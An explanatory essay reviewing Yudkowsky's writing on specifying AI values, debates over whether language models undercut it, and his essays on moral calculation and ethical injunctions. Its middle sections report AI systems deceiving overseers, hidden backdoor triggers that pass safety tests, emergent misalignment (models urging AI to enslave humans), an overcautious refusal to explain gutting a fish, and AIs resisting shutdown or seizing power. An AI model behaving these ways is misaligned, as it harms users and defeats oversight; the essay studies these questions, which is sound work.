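In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky attacks a plan that the researcher Bill Hibbard published in 2001. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotions, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky had objected that such an AI would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognise human expressions better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by tiny pictures.

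Yudkowsky answers with a story that may not be true, since he has heard several versions and never found the source. Researchers working for the US Army took 200 photos, half of camouflaged tanks among trees and half of trees alone. They trained a neural network on 100 of the photos and tested it on the other 100, and it classified every one correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Holding back half the photos for testing was good practice, but it didn't reveal the problem because those photos had the same weather pattern as the training photos.

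A learner can classify images it has not seen only if it favours some ways of sorting images over others before it sees any data, a tendency known as *inductive bias*. Suppose an image has just three pixels, each black or white. There are 8 such images, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. After a teacher has labelled seven of the images, two ways of sorting them remain, and these disagree about the eighth. A learner that began by treating all 256 as equally plausible has learned nothing about that image. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 to the power of *that* number. Any practical training set would include only a tiny fraction of these images, and a learner without inductive bias would learn nothing about the rest.

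Yudkowsky concludes that training examples do not determine a single concept. If an AI has learned from pictures of smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car, it could later group molecular smiley faces with the smiles or with everything else, and both choices would fit its training. Hibbard finds one of them obviously wrong because he knows what he wants the AI to do. Some new cases would also force people to rethink their own concepts. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether it was murder to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman who was still breathing but had severe brain damage, because no ancient Greek was ever in her position.

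The essay ends with a separate claim that does not depend on the counting. Suppose Hibbard gave the AI exactly his own concept of a human smile. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work as intended. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. Better recognition would not prevent this, because the AI already recognises smiles correctly and the mistake was to make smiles the goal. In 2004 Hibbard proposed that people's expressions of agreement should help to define happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

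### An AI that works out the question

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky that is not part of *Mere Goodness*, argues that more careful instructions would not help much either. It describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair tries to use it to save his mother from a burning building. The device does not understand English, so he tells it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He also cares about her health and her state of mind, and would accept the death of the family dog but perhaps not that of a stranger. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all of human morality.

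Giving an AI the goal of satisfying people's wants would not avoid these problems, because the AI would do better by making its programmer want something easy to supply, such as iron atoms. *Morality as Fixed Computation* suggests a better approach, using the example of a calculator whose transistors encode a very complicated question. The calculator cannot inspect its transistors or print the question out, so an AI that helps it has to examine them, find the question and answer it. Humans are in the same position, with the question encoded in their brains.

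Yudkowsky had already proposed a goal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. Giving Fred box A would not help him, since he would have chosen box B if he had known the diamond was there. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, applies this idea to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown further together, and it would act where their wishes agreed. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow his hatred, his extrapolated wishes do not include the murder.

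The AI uses three quantities to judge how far to trust its results. *Spread* measures how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are. *Muddle* measures how far they contradict themselves, as when a person would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The AI weighs preferences by their strength and clarity, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It needs much more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one. If the results are too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

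An AI that extrapolates from people's minds as they already are would gain nothing by making them love iron atoms, so CEV avoids that failure. It also partly answers a problem with Yudkowsky's metaethics, that a person might reach different final views after hearing the same kinds of arguments in different orders. In CEV's terms, that person's wishes have a large spread, and the AI should leave the options open. This is cautious, but it does not settle which final view is right. If most people's wishes had a large spread, the AI would have little to do beyond preventing disasters. Someone also still has to choose the method of extrapolation, which Yudkowsky's paper calls "something complicated" and does not specify. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later entry on a site that hosts much of his work on AI, presents the same idea as an account of what people should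 do, so the gaps in CEV are also gaps in the moral theory.

### Did language models prove him wrong?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI should therefore conclude that aligning AI is easier than it had thought. His argument concerned value identification, MIRI's term for the separate task of producing something that can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones and that people can use. An AI that privately understands morality does not count, since it might lie or stay silent. But people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good, and Barnett thought its answers were nearly as reliable as an average person's. He acknowledged that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values,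 and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2024 that readers had misunderstood *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which is about how much information has to get into a system's *preferences* for it to deliver what people want. He guessed a few tens of thousands of bits, though anything between a hundred and a billion would pose about the same problem. The essay leaves open how people would supply them, which might be by answering 13,333 yes-or-no questions. It uses an Outcome Pump instead of an AI because it is not about what an AI could know. If asked in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict what people would say about the essay's burning building, he would have said "OBVIOUSLY yes".

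He is right about that essay, but Barnett has a good case about the wider argument. *Magical Categories* says the real problem of Friendly AI is communicating the boundaries of concepts like "good", and that solving it requires something beyond learning from examples humans have labelled. Barnett also cites a paper in which Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In 2010, Yudkowsky approved of someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has since admitted that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to handle language so well so early. People who learned about AI from these writings are unlikely to have predicted a program that could give decent moral advice while still being weak enough to control.

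It is less clear how much this helps. One of Barnett's critics pointed out that a program can also phone a stranger and ask what is good, yet nobody thinks this solves part of the problem. Another commenter replied that a stranger is slow and knows little about the situation, while an AI could consult a language model that was part of itself. That reply is fair if the model only gives advice. But a powerful AI that searches for whatever outcome the model rates most highly may find one that the model rates highly by mistake. Barnett says the old essays required only an ordinary person's judgement. That is true of the wish essay, but *Magical Categories* is also about cases that nobody has yet imagined, and people themselves would have to argue over those.

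Language models also act on instructions, and a year later Barnett restated his main point as being about this behaviour. Around 2015, many people who worried about AI imagined a system that would follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but language models usually carry out instructions as their users intended. A reply to Yudkowsky's comment added that an AI must understand human values before anyone can train it to act on them, and that people used to fear an AI capable of such understanding would already be dangerous. In fact the understanding came first, so developers can aim their training at it. This seems the most important change language models have brought, although good behaviour in training might still come from deception instead of real concern. Yudkowsky wrote only that people who find the evidence very hopeful are mistaken and that explaining why would take another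 post.

Barnett also asked Yudkowsky what evidence would count against his view, and whether it would be enough for a model to do many remote jobs as well as a very able person, generally follow instructions as intended, and let people shut it down. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) later discussed Yudkowsky's more recent work. They have a stake in the dispute, since their critics say that their company's work will destroy the world. But Barnett's question is reasonable, because a theory that predicts disaster only above some unstated level of intelligence cannot be tested below that level.

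The AI researcher Alex Turner argued that Yudkowsky's counting argument is wrong to ignore how well neural networks generalise. Turner asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces, and it gave the right answer. Yudkowsky had also ridiculed the idea of training a network to play chess from examples of winning and losing games, but networks trained on chess games do now play. One defender of Yudkowsky replied that developers had rewarded the model for answers that people rate highly, so the right answer shows only that it has learned what people like to hear. That defence concedes a good deal, because to please its raters the model must have learned roughly what people count as a smile.

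Turner is right that the size of the number proves little. Almost all of those ways of sorting images are patternless, and no practical learner gives them much weight. The counting argument shows that success depends on inductive bias, but it gives no reason to expect neural networks to have a bad one, and their bias has turned out to be good for ordinary concepts. They may still be less reliable in situations far from their training. Turner's criticism also does not address the other half of *Magical Categories*, since an AI with a perfect concept of a smile could still do terrible things to produce more smiles.

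### Does good behaviour carry over?

Experiments can now test how far training in one setting changes behaviour in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Yudkowsky had asked whether programmers would write, line by line, the code for an AI that came to hate them. Nobody wrote such code in this experiment, but a little training brought out villain-like behaviour.

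The finding is also encouraging, because if bad traits come together, good ones may too. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss it in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. They call the finding a positive update, "albeit a minor one", and give two reasons why it matters little for superintelligence. First, they doubt that the concept the model has learned quite matches goodness. The model might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They cite an older model, Llama 2, that refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that this would be unethical. Second, they argue that having a concept of goodness is different from acting on it. For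 example, ChatGPT has encouraged psychotic people's delusions even though it says that nobody should.

This restates the old argument with a different emphasis. *Magical Categories* was mostly about getting the right concept into the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares still doubt that an AI's concept of goodness would be accurate enough for a superintelligence to pursue, but they add that even a perfect concept might not control what the AI does. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they say that an AI is unlikely to adopt preferences just because its training text mentions them, and that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target.

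Later experiments show that traits carry over unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow bad training makes a model misaligned on a wide range of questions, but much more on some than on others. They could partly predict which questions would be most affected from the model's internal activity on them before that training. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's account of work by Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, a model can also pass standard safety tests and misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger the testers don't know about. In another of Evans's experiments, a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. The owl experiment supports Yudkowsky's claim that what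 a learner takes from its data depends on the learner, since a human reading the numbers would have learned nothing about owls.

What these results mean for safety depends on how precise an AI's values have to be. Shortly before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote an essay on the 2025 book. In it he accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI would ruin the future if it pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with enough power, but he denies that anyone needs to build such an AI. Developers could aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power. Its motives could be quite strange as long as it refused whenever it had the chance to do these things. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, and many are still reliable enough to use. Carlsmith also thinks that people who treat an AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence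 of danger should treat its good behaviour there as evidence of safety.

Carlsmith's proposal lowers the standard that training has to meet but does not remove the difficulty. An AI with a strong enough goal may find a harmful plan that its refusals do not quite cover, much as the Outcome Pump used the window once explosions were forbidden. Carlsmith acknowledges this and says that relying on strange minds smarter than humans to turn down power seems extremely dangerous. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares mainly because he would ask an AI to follow certain rules about its own conduct instead of trusting it to calculate what would be best for the world.

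## When to trust calculation, feeling or rules

Like AI developers, people have to choose between following rules and calculating what would be best. According to the book's contents page on Read the Sequences, the biggest challenge is knowing when to trust messy impulses about particular cases and when to replace them with simple principles that allow no exceptions. Most of the essays in Yudkowsky's "Quantified Humanism" urge readers to calculate when lives are at stake, even if the answer feels wrong. Two of the essays defend rules that hold even when a calculation favours breaking them.

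### Birds and children

*Scope Insensitivity* opens with a survey in which researchers asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, another offered $78 to save 20,000, and the third offered $88 to save 200,000. In another study, a 600-fold increase in the stated death risk from chlorinated drinking water raised the amount people would pay only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

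Yudkowsky gives two possible explanations. People may picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel, and that feeling doesn't depend on the number of birds. Or they may be paying for the satisfaction of having done their duty. Each group in the bird survey saw only one number, so nobody judged that 200,000 birds matter hardly more than 2,000. Few people could afford to offer a hundred times as much, but a limited budget doesn't explain why the offers hardly rose.

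In *One Life Against the World*, Yudkowsky recalls that he once turned a stranger's life around with an anonymous blog comment, and that it felt as good as a major scientific insight. He concludes that feelings are a poor measure of how much good an act does. He imagines a man who drags one deaf child off a railway track and then does nothing as the train approaches a second child, because he has already done something unimaginably good. Yudkowsky thinks a philanthropist makes the same mistake by spending $10 million on a disease that affects 100 people when the money is just as likely to cure one that kills 10,000.

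The two cases differ because saving the second child takes nothing from the first, whereas the philanthropist has to leave one group without help. The philosopher John Taurek argued that in such a conflict nobody is obliged to save the larger group. Sung replies in *Never Just Save the Few* that even someone almost completely persuaded by Taurek ought not simply to save the smaller group. Yudkowsky goes much further, saying that anyone who knowingly saves one life instead of two is as damned as a murderer. His examples don't support that, since they never compare failing to save someone with killing them.

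### The price of certainty

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that conflicts with expected utility. Yudkowsky changes the numbers in *The Allais Paradox* to simplify the arithmetic:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |
| Second pair | 34% chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing | 33% chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |

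Most people prefer A in the first pair and B in the second. Take any utility function over amounts of money, and let *x*, *y* and *z* be the numbers it gives to $24,000, $27,000 and nothing. Preferring A in the first pair means that

*x* > (33/34)*y* + (1/34)*z*.

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 and then adding 0.66*z* gives

0.34*x* + 0.66*z* > 0.33*y* + 0.67*z*.

The left side is now the expected utility of A in the second pair, and the right side is that of B. An expected utility maximiser who chooses A in the first pair must therefore choose A in the second, however they value money. Yudkowsky stresses in a follow-up post, *Allais Malaise*, that neither popular choice is irrational by itself. Someone who needs $24,000 for a lifesaving operation should take A both times, and someone with a million dollars in the bank should take B both times.

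The second pair of gambles is a 34% chance of playing the first, and Yudkowsky uses this to take money from anyone with the popular preferences. A switch, initially set to A, determines whether the player gets option A or option B of the first pair at 12:05. Before noon, the player faces the second pair and pays a penny to move the switch to B. At noon, Yudkowsky rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, the player now faces the first pair and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. In *Zut Allais!* (2008), Yudkowsky asks whether readers would still do this if the prize were 24,000 lives and each move of the switch cost one life.

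The same essay describes an experiment on a related inconsistency. A gambler in Las Vegas put a higher price on bet A but preferred to play bet B. The experimenter sold him A for 550 points, swapped it for B and bought B back for 401. The gambler laughed at losing 149 points and said he had no qualms.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that people can reasonably care about how good and bad outcomes are spread, as well as about their average. In her theory, the value of a gamble between a prize and nothing is the utility of the prize multiplied by a *weight* that depends on its probability. Suppose a cautious person assigns utilities of 95 to $24,000 and 100 to $27,000, and gives a probability *p* the weight *p*/(2 − *p*). In the first pair, A scores 95 and B scores 94.3. In the second, A scores 19.5 and B scores 19.8. This person has the popular preferences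 and a definite set of values. The algebra above doesn't refute these preferences, because it assumes that utilities must be multiplied by the probabilities themselves, which Buchak disputes.

Cautious people can also avoid losing the two pennies if they foresee that they will move the switch back and so refuse to pay for the first move. But they would then be willing to pay someone to lock the switch at B, to protect themselves from their own later choice. Valuing certainty in this way makes planning awkward and sometimes expensive, a drawback much less damaging than a contradiction. In the comments on *Allais Malaise*, Yudkowsky said the best argument he knew for the popular choices was that someone who is certain to receive money in a few years can make plans now that depend on it, such as taking out a loan.

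### Lives, hiccups and dust specks

*Feeling Moral* compares saving 400 lives for certain with taking a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Yudkowsky says most people choose to save the 400, although the gamble saves 450 on average. He then describes the same options in terms of deaths. Either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 do. He says most people then choose the gamble.

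He gives no figures, but Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found the same pattern in a 1981 experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the options as lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain one, but when they described the same options as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Buchak's theory does not justify this reversal, because the outcomes and probabilities are identical under both descriptions. But it would allow a cautious person to choose the certain option both times, so the reversal does not show which answer is right. Yudkowsky relies on the principle he sums up as "shut up and multiply" to determine that.

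*Feeling Moral* is an edited version of *Circular Altruism*, a January 2008 post. In the original, Yudkowsky also asked whether it would be better to torture one person for 50 years or to put a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eyes of a googolplex people. A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros, and a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros. He prefers the torture. In the book, he replaces this example with a choice between a googolplex hiccups and one person being slowly torn apart by sharks. He says that anyone who thinks hiccups are at all bad must accept, "on pain of decision-theoretic incoherence", that enough of them would be worse than the shark attack.

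That claim is false. Suppose one hiccup has a badness of 1/2, a second adds 1/4, a third adds 1/8 and so on, while a shark attack has a badness of 10. The total for any number of hiccups stays below 1, yet these numbers form a valid utility function. "Shut up and multiply" therefore combines two principles, multiplying by probabilities and multiplying by the number of people, and the Allais argument concerns only the first. The second needs a moral premise, which Yudkowsky supplies in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*. He says that the value of saving one life does not depend on how many other lives there are on the far side of the planet. If the same holds for hiccups, each one is as bad as the last and their total badness has no upper limit.

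*Circular Altruism* has a better argument. Torturing one person for 50 years seems less bad than torturing a googol people for one second less each. That in turn seems less bad than torturing a googol times as many people for two seconds less than 50 years. Fifty years contain about 1.6 billion seconds, so repeating this step would cut the torture to a single second long before the number of people reached a googolplex. Further steps could make the pain milder until it was no worse than a speck. Anyone who still prefers the specks must reject one of these steps or accept circular preferences.

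Some people reject adding up harms altogether. In a discussion of the later post *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, one commenter wrote that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are isolated events that never combine into a mountain of pain. Nobody experiences the total, but nobody experiences the total of a thousand deaths either, and almost everyone thinks a disaster that kills a thousand is worse than one that kills ten. A more moderate view is that harms add up only when they are compared with harms of similar severity. This fits most people's reactions, but people who hold it accept every step of Yudkowsky's argument and deny the conclusion, so their preferences are circular.

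Another comment in that discussion asked whether anyone would accept ten years of annoying pain to avoid a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. Few people would. People also risk dying in a car crash when they drive to a distant shop to save a little money. If everyone in the crowd would rather face a one-in-a-googolplex risk of torture than get a speck of dust in their eye, choosing a victim by lot gives each of them the option they prefer. This is probably the strongest argument for Yudkowsky's answer, though it doesn't justify torturing a particular person who was never part of the lottery.

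### One scale for many values

Yudkowsky attacks theories that reduce every value to happiness, but he also wants to put all values on one scale. These positions are consistent, because a utility function can take a thousand different goods into account and still produce one number. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, he says the value of a single event can be as complicated as anyone likes. For example, he would rather music were composed by people than by mindless machines, because then somebody has the joy of composing it. He wants simplicity only in the next stage, when people multiply that value by quantities and probabilities.

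He also argues that people have to make trade-offs. If saving lives had absolute priority, some tiny effect on somebody's safety would settle every decision, and music would never influence what anyone did. The computer scientist Peter Norvig made the same point about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. If their First Law, which forbids harm to humans, had strict priority, their other two laws would never affect their behaviour.

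On the opposing view, people can make trade-offs without an exact scale. Someone who cannot decide between careers as a musician and a doctor may still be undecided after the hospital offers another $100 a year. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra money should have settled the choice. Yudkowsky's argument rules out absolute priority but leaves room for such rough comparisons. Even on his own account, it is not always right to multiply by quantity. *Value is Fragile* describes a future that repeats one perfect experience forever as almost worthless, so a million copies of that experience are not worth a million times as much as one. Before multiplying, people have to know which goods add up, and they can't learn that from arithmetic.

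### Rules against one's own conclusions

In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky describes revolutionaries who sincerely believe they are better than the corrupt people in power, but become corrupt once they take over. He suggests that evolution favoured this pattern because those who gained power left more descendants. Humans therefore run on "corrupted hardware", which makes self-serving acts seem good for everyone. Because people cannot detect this bias by introspection, he recommends rules such as never cheating to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe.

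An invented example shows how much doubt this could justify. Suppose robbing a bank would be for the best in one of every 10,000 cases in which someone considers it, and people always recognise that case. If in 1% of the other cases they wrongly convince themselves that it would be for the best, there will be about 100 mistaken robbers for every one who is right.

*Ethical Injunctions* calls such rules *ethical injunctions* and gives a second reason for them. Some acts usually turn out well but occasionally lead to disasters the person never considered. Yudkowsky's main example is self-deception. A comforting false belief may do no harm for years, until the believer finds a lump and prays instead of seeing a doctor.

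Yudkowsky doesn't think these prohibitions are ultimate moral truths. A mind that made accurate estimates and had no tendency to be corrupted by power would not need them. He would not conclude that something had gone wrong if a well-designed Friendly AI pushed one person in front of a train to save five. Minds that overestimated how much their self-serving acts harmed others would need the opposite rule, because otherwise they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

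An AI can make the same kind of mistake without a human taste for power, since an AI with the wrong goals will also calculate that terrible acts are for the best. Yudkowsky accepts this for an AI still in development. He would like it to shut itself down automatically if it decided that it should deceive its programmers. It should not first calculate whether shutting down was best, because faulty goals would distort that calculation too. He had not worked out the mathematics of such a rule. The exemption for flawless minds therefore has little practical use until someone can tell which minds are flawless.

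An ethical injunction itself rests on a calculation, and Yudkowsky accepts this, calling it "consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up". A would-be bank robber could then redo the calculation and include the chance of being corrupted. Yudkowsky replies that this reasoning may be corrupted too, and that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always seem to want weaker rules. The reply has some force, because a tempted person will probably underestimate their own chance of error, whereas a rule adopted in advance does not depend on their estimate. Still, the same sort of brain has to choose the rules, and Yudkowsky isn't sure that any of them should be absolute. He cites Norwegian saboteurs who sank a ferry in the Second World War to keep heavy water from Germany's atomic programme. They decided not to warn a watchman who had helped them. Eighteen people died, and Yudkowsky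 writes that he "can't say a word against it".

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 made these questions urgent for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding customers. MacAskill said within days that effective altruists should firmly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means. The case resembles the ones Yudkowsky warned about, but it is uncertain evidence for his theory because Bankman-Fried denied stealing and may have acted from ambition or carelessness.

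Bankman-Fried also took multiplication to an extreme. Earlier that year the economist Tyler Cowen had asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and he was willing to keep playing. After ten rounds the average number of worlds is 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840. Someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as Buchak allows, can refuse to play without breaking any ethical injunction.

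### What rationality is for

*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the last essay in the sequence, describes a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly. The being lets a person take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. Many philosophers say it is rational to take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box. He thinks that if "rational" people reliably end up poorer, they should change their idea of what is rational.

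*Something to Protect* explains what might motivate someone to do that. Suppose a parent believes that rational people always choose certainty, and their daughter is one of the 500 people in danger in *Feeling Moral*. Saving 400 people for certain gives her an 80% chance of survival, and the gamble gives her 90%. A parent who cares more about the daughter than about being rational will choose the gamble and conclude that their idea of rationality was wrong.

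This is a better argument for the gamble than the average of 450 lives saved, because it does not require adding lives together. As long as nobody knows who would be among the 400, each of the 500 has a better chance of surviving with the gamble, so even someone who agrees with Taurek could choose it. It is less clear that caring intensely makes people think better. A desperate parent may do the arithmetic or pay for a useless cure. Yudkowsky's main evidence is his own experience of thinking better only once he had something terribly important to do.
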